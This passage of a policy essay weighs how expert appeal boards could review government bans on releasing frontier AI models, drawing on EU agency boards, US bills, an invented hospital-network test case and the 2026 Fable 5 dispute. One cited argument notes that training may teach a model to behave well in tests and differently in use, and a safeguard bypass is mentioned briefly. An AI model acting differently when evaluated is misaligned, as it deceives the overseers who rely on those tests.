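The objection about safeguards is mostly legal, because it depends on whether the law covers a model with or without them. Judges and board members would interpret the law for themselves, and an engineer would add little.

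The regulator answers the objection about hints by saying that the listed weaknesses are so common that any competent attacker would try them first. A court looking for manifest error would uphold the ban, because the regulator considered the objection and gave a plausible answer. A board under full review would ask whether the answer is true. An engineer on the panel could read the list and the logs and check whether any of the weaknesses is specific to this hospital's network. If the model went first to a weakness it could hardly have guessed, the regulator's answer is wrong. The board would then set the ban aside, and the regulator would have to repeat the test without the list.

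Full review does not help the developer challenge the number of retries. Fifty attempts take an attacker almost no effort, and five may be closer to what a beginner would do. Both choices are defensible, and under the *BASF Grenzach* judgment a difference of opinion does not prove an error. Only a board making a fresh assessment would choose its own number, and the ban would depend on that choice.

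| | Hints in the instructions | Number of retries | Rival model released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court, manifest error | Is the regulator's answer plausible? The ban stands | Could a reasonable regulator allow 50? The ban stands | Leaves it out, because it came after the decision |
| Board, full review | Is the answer correct? The ban falls if the logs contradict it | Is 50 an error? The ban stands | Usually leaves it out for the same reason |
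| Board, fresh assessment | Does the model pass the threshold without the hints? The board needs a new test | Which number best represents a real attacker? Either side could win | Does the model still add much? The ban may fall |

A fresh assessment could also go badly for the developer. People usually get better at drawing out a model's abilities as they gain experience with it, so a test repeated months later might show a larger gap than the regulator found.

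The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5 mixed these questions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the bypass consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work without a bypass. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that 126 people from the security industry signed a letter making a similar argument. One signatory, Alex Stamos, told Reuters that Anthropic and the company that found the bypass disagreed about how serious it was (TechCentral's *US scored 'own goal' with ban on top Anthropic model*). Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies that company as Amazon.

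An engineer on an appeal board could have given the same code to several models and compared the results, probably within days. That would have settled whether Fable was unusual, but not whether a government may restrict one model when others are just as capable, which is a question of law and policy.

The wording of the law also matters. The invented law has a numerical threshold, but real proposals are looser. In the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, a catastrophic risk includes a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Under such wording, a developer that proves the harm unlikely may still lose, as the companies in the *Nouryon* case did when the law required only a "concern".

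### Tests without settled guidelines

ECHA's board can rely on agreed methods, such as the international guideline that exposed the weakness in the benpat order. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes similar advantages in medicines regulation. Regulators know most of the things that can go wrong with a drug, such as liver damage, and have statistical models for them. A drug also remains the same molecule, so data from thousands of patients all concern one product.

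They argue that frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Nobody can list all the harms, let alone give each a probability. Other companies can modify a model or build it into new software, which may change its risks. Training may also teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use. They add that the conditions might hold as testing methods improve.

Methods for evaluating frontier AI are still underdeveloped. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examine the private evaluators that several US states and members of Congress want to license. They find no standards or institutions for establishing whether evaluators are competent or their methods valid. They want evaluators to admit when no reliable method exists for a question. An appeal board could usefully enforce that rule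 even when it cannot tell which side is right.

A regulator could make its choices easier to review by publishing a test protocol in advance. If the protocol in the invented case had allowed ten retries, using 50 would have been an error that a board, or even a court, could correct. The protocol would also need a rule against giving the model hints about the test network. Such documents are hard to keep current. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reports that in the United States, approval to collect information from companies can by itself take up to 208 days, and recommends that Congress exempt AI regulation from several such procedures. Non-binding guidance is quicker to update, but a regulator can depart from it more easily.

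Tests of AI models are easier to repeat than tests of chemicals. A study of rats and their offspring takes many months and kills the animals, so a board can hardly order another one. Engineers can repeat an automated test of a model in hours or days, and even the experiment with 80 volunteers would probably take only a few weeks. An AI board could therefore settle some disputes by testing, if it had access to the model and the computing power to run it.

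Kalkar and colleagues propose something similar for disputes between private evaluators and the companies they assess. A "skilled panel" of evaluators who had no part in the original work would review the contested finding or test again, and a common fund would pay for it. Nobody has tried this for AI, but the proposal is adapted from the UK Financial Conduct Authority's power to require an independent expert to review a firm at the firm's expense.

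### Finding members without ties to developers

The people who know most about drawing out a model's abilities often work for the companies that build models, or did recently. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that qualified evaluators are few and overlap heavily with developers' staff and contractors. Evaluators and developers also share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. One group of researchers warns of an intellectual "monoculture". An appeal board drawn from this group might have the same blind spots as the regulator and the developer.

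Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules could leave the board with no eligible engineers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose a board has a list of 20 engineers, each with recent ties to two of the five. If ties are spread evenly, a case brought by one developer excludes eight engineers and leaves 12. But a ban also benefits the developer's competitors, and if ties to them count as well, the rule excludes all 20.

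The rule would therefore have to be narrower than "no connection with the industry". Kalkar and colleagues endorse excluding evaluators who hold shares in the company under assessment, or whose close relatives do. Unlike a past job, shares can be sold, so a board could extend that exclusion to shares in any frontier developer. It would also have to exclude anyone who had tested the contested model. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their companies, so the outsiders who know a model best will increasingly be ineligible to hear appeals about it.

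Independent experts are easier to find for cyberattacks than for AI in general, because many security specialists have never worked for an AI developer. They could judge whether a test attack was realistic, while a machine learning specialist judged the elicitation. A standing list like the plant variety office's would let a chair pick the right combination for each case. The list should also cover biology, since many of the most feared uses of AI involve pathogens. To check its members' competence, the board could mix simulated cases with known answers into their routine work, a method from forensic science that Kalkar and colleagues recommend for evaluators.

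### Evidence that the developer cannot see

In the invented case, the developer found the hints because it had the logs. A regulator might refuse to hand over such logs, since a record of successful attacks on a hospital network could show others how to attack hospitals. Governments also withhold evidence to protect intelligence sources. Anthropic says the order against Fable came without specific details of the national security concern. Even the general rules may be secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, to obtain the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models.

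Secrecy undermines full review as the chemicals board practises it, because that board considers only the appellant's arguments. If the developer cannot see the logs, it cannot raise the objection about hints, and the panel's engineers would have no reason to look for hints themselves. An AI board handling secret evidence would need either a duty to search for errors itself or a specialist with security clearance who could see the file and argue for the developer. British courts use such "special advocates" in some national security cases, though an advocate who cannot discuss the evidence with the client may miss what the client's engineers would notice.

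Under its rules for sensitive material, the General Court can in exceptional cases rely on information that one party has not seen. If that party were the developer, the judges would have to find any flaw in the logs without its help. A technically qualified member would probably be most useful in such a case, because nobody else independent of the regulator could check the work.

Secrecy should go no further than necessary. Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving an evaluator's full report to the company and the evaluators' supervisor, the relevant parts to a panel deciding a dispute, and a statement of the result and its limits to the public. A regulator could treat its own tests the same way and withhold only the attack steps that would help criminals.

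### Fifteen months is too long

An appeal at ECHA takes about 15 months on average. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and they ended after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of close work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised, a provisional order suspending a model would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the commerce secretary made a fresh finding (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026)). If an appeal against a final order took 15 months, the order would expire about a year before the appeal was decided, unless it was renewed.

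By then the developer would probably have replaced the model. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an evaluator's findings should apply only to the version tested, so the ruling might not cover the new one. The ruling could still be useful if it settled a question of method for every later case, such as whether test instructions may contain hints. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, shows the problem with ruling too narrowly. Darmon and Reed (2026), in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, count fewer than 250 cases in five years, compared with hundreds of billions of moderation decisions, and most rulings affected only nearly identical posts. They blame the slow pace on prominent members who could work only part-time.

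Haste may explain some of the poor reasoning in the ACER board's ruling on electricity costs, which took four months. An AI board would have to be much faster to be useful. It would perhaps start with smaller files than a chemicals appeal, and it could rule first on whether the test was valid and leave other questions until later. A ruling on the test within 30 to 60 days seems possible for a full-time board with its own technical staff, but no EU board has shown that it can do this.

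### Should a ban apply during the appeal?

A release ban is more like EASA's decisions, which stay in force during an appeal, than ECHA's test orders, which are suspended. This is because a release cannot be undone. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and no later ruling can get them back.

The length of the appeal also affects whether bans should be suspended while it is heard. Suppose half of all contested bans are mistaken, and a mistaken ban costs the developer and its customers €100 million a month. Over a 15-month appeal, a mistaken ban costs €1.5 billion, so keeping bans in force costs an average of €750 million per case. Suspending them causes, on average, half the harm a rightly banned model would do in that time, so suspension is better only if that harm is below €1.5 billion. For a two-month appeal, the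 threshold is €200 million. A fast board therefore weakens developers' case for suspension and reduces their need for it.

American law treats refusing a licence differently from taking one away. Mark and Scher explain that a company has a constitutional claim to a fair procedure only once it has a legitimate entitlement, and that courts generally require a hearing before the government ends a licence. In an emergency the hearing can come afterwards, as the Supreme Court accepted long ago for the seizure of spoiled food. The developer in the invented case has not released its model, so nobody depends on it yet. The argument for a prior hearing, or for a short delay, is much stronger when a regulator recalls a model that hospitals and companies already use.

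Partial access is a sensible middle course. Gold reports that before the US government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it let the company supply Mythos to organisations the government had approved. A board could order something similar during an appeal, as long as the developer runs the model on its own computers and can cut off access. It could also make the regulator justify the ban again after a fixed period, as in the FRONTIER Act.

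### Nobody appeals against a permission

A developer whose model is barred has a strong reason to appeal. If the regulator wrongly permits a dangerous model, the developer has no reason to appeal, and the people at risk may not know of the danger. Suppose a regulator wrongly bars ten models and wrongly permits ten, and a board finds seven of every ten errors that reach it. If only developers can appeal, the board corrects seven wrongful bans and no wrongful permissions. A regulator that wants to avoid losing appeals would then have a reason to approve doubtful models, and a more expert board would strengthen that incentive.

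Critics would often have no permission to contest, because developers in the EU can release models without the Commission's approval. They would instead be complaining that the Commission had done nothing. The AI Act lets companies that build products on a model complain about breaches, but a complaint does not force the Commission to restrict anything. Going to court is hard too. A hospital that fears AI-assisted attacks, for example, cannot show individual concern under the *Plaumann* test, because it is in the same position as every other hospital.

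The Institute for Security and Technology identifies a similar gap in a US proposal. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Opponents would then have no finding to challenge.

EU environmental law offers a partial solution by letting qualifying organisations ask an EU body to review certain decisions and then sue over its reply, as three groups did over the genetically modified soybean. The legislature could give similar rights to consumer or security organisations for AI models, and let them appeal to the board instead of going straight to court. Developers would object that competitors could fund such appeals to cause delay. A rule that the model stays available during the appeal, unless the board decides otherwise, would limit the delay.

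Outside groups would still lack evidence, because they cannot test a model's full abilities. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the supervisor of private evaluators check a random sample of assessments, along with those where errors would be most serious and those that draw credible complaints. Someone could check a regulator's permissions in the same way. The board probably should not do this, because it would then judge appeals against decisions it had prompted. The AI Act's scientific panel, which can already alert the Commission to dangerous models, would be a better choice.

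### Other places to put the experts

Most proposals for regulating frontier models bring in experts at the first decision. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a licensing authority with an AI Safety Board that could shut models down and a Scientific Advisory Group to inform it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" at which regulators would rely on independent tests. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could ask for more tests, further training or better safeguards. This process would settle many disputes before anyone appealed, much as EASA's engineers settle most disagreements with manufacturers.

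Even a good first decision needs a check, because the people who made it have a position to defend. The MONITOR Act, introduced in the US Senate, would require approval before release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Mark and Scher argue that if the US constitution's free speech guarantee covers AI models, a licensing scheme will normally need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts and a burden of proof on the government. They leave the review to judges. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could first ask for an expedited hearing inside the administration, where the commerce secretary would have to justify the order. That hearing would be a natural place for a technical panel.

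A US AI regulator might acquire an appeal body by copying FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA. Brokers can appeal FINRA's disciplinary rulings to a council of industry and outside members, then to the federal securities regulator, and only then to a court. Copying that structure would bring in expert review, along with the industry influence that FINRA's critics dislike.

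#### A specialised tribunal

In *Law at the speed of innovation*, Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a US magistrate judge in Colorado, argues for a separate AI tribunal because generalist judges with crowded dockets cannot study every new technology in detail. Her main model is the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, created in 1970 to decide disputes between the US labour department and employers. The commission is independent of the department whose citations it reviews, so it is more separate from the regulator than an EU board of appeal is from its agency. She accepts that many AI disputes need no AI expertise, and that the field may be too broad for one tribunal.

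The commission lost its quorum in April 2023, when a member's term ended, and could not decide cases for at least two years. A tribunal for frontier AI would also depend on governments to fill its few seats, and a government that disliked its rulings could leave them empty. An EU board is also vulnerable, but less so, because alternates can step in.

#### Courts with their own experts

Dominguez Braswell's other idea is cheaper. An ordinary court could send a technical question to a tribunal of specialists, receive a non-binding answer and decide the case itself. In the invented case, the court would ask whether the hints could explain the result. No new body would need the power to overrule a regulator.

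EU judges could already do something close to this with their unused power to appoint experts. The legislature could also create assistant rapporteurs, officials who help judges prepare cases, and recruit some of them from technical fields. But an expert's answer would change the outcome only if the legal test allowed it. Suppose the expert told the court that the hints probably explained most of the result but that the regulator's view was not absurd. Under the manifest error test, the ban would still stand. Appointed experts would help a court notice implausible reasoning, but they would help it correct ordinary mistakes only under a stricter standard of review.

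Darmon and Reed want a different institution, a court inside each AI company that would interpret the principles guiding its models' behavior. It would not review government decisions. They place it inside the company because its members need technical knowledge and influence over training, but that closeness would disqualify it from judging a regulator's case against the same company.

### What the EU would have to change

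Because the Commission, rather than an agency, takes these decisions, the EU legislature would have to amend the AI Act to create an appeal body. It has three main options.

The EU could turn the AI Office into an agency with power to take its own decisions, and a board of appeal could then follow the usual pattern. The obstacle is the *Meroni* doctrine, from a 1958 judgment, which prevents the EU from handing broad policy choices to agencies. In 2014, the Court of Justice upheld the securities agency ESMA's power to ban certain trades in emergencies, because the legislation set precise conditions and courts could review the bans. A power to bar AI models that crossed a defined danger threshold might pass the same test, but a power to weigh a model's economic benefits against its risks probably would not. The Commission would also have to give up a politically important power, which it has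 shown no sign of wanting to do.

The legislature could instead leave the decisions with the Commission and create an independent body to review them. No existing board of appeal reviews Commission decisions, and a panel with power to annul them would face serious constitutional objections, since the treaties give that power to the EU courts. An advisory body like the ECB's review board would be easier to create. To give its advice more force than the ECB board's had in the Latvian bank's case, the law could require the Commission to publish the advice, as far as secrecy allows, and explain any departure from it. The General Court could then compare the two texts, which the TenneT case showed it does well.

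The third option is a specialised court under Article 257 TFEU, attached to the General Court. The EU has had one such court, the Civil Service Tribunal, which heard disputes between EU institutions and their staff from 2005 to 2016. A specialised court would be more independent than any board. Its members would have to be qualified for judicial office, so few engineers could join, and the Council would have to appoint them unanimously. The court would gain experience with AI cases but might still review decisions for manifest error unless the legislature or the Court of Justice changed the test.

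An agency with a board would give the closest technical review, and an advisory body would be the quickest to create. The choices in the table would matter in either case.

| Design choice | Evidence for it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Full review of the regulator's technical reasons | *Aquind* treats it as necessary for effective protection, and the objection about hints succeeds only with it | Helps little while experts disagree about test methods |
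| Arguments set by the developer, but a duty to search for errors in secret evidence | *BASF Grenzach* shows that a narrow scope suits a small panel, and Anthropic received no details to answer | The wider duty needs more staff and time |
| At least two technical members per case, from a standing list | ECHA's board depends on one scientist, while the plant variety office can choose members to fit the case | The pool is small and close to developers |
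| Power to order new tests from evaluators with no part in the first ones | AI tests are quick to repeat, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar panel | Untried for AI |
| A published test protocol | ECHA's board used an international guideline to find the flaw in the benpat order | Needs updating every few months |
| A ruling on the test's validity within 30 to 60 days | The Fable controls lasted 18 days, and orders under the July FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 or 90 | ACER's board gave poor reasons after four months |
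| Ban stays in force, with supervised partial access where safe | EASA's rule, the impossibility of recalling published weights, and the limited release of Mythos in June | A mistaken ban still costs the developer sales |
| Appeals by qualified organisations, and random checks of permissions by another body | At ECHA only companies' complaints normally reach the board, and environmental groups already have review rights | Outsiders lack access to models, and competitors could misuse appeals |
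| Separate budget and full-time members | ACER's board received its own budget line after doubts about its independence, and part-time members slowed Meta's Oversight Board | Expensive if there are few appeals, and no guarantee of good reasoning |
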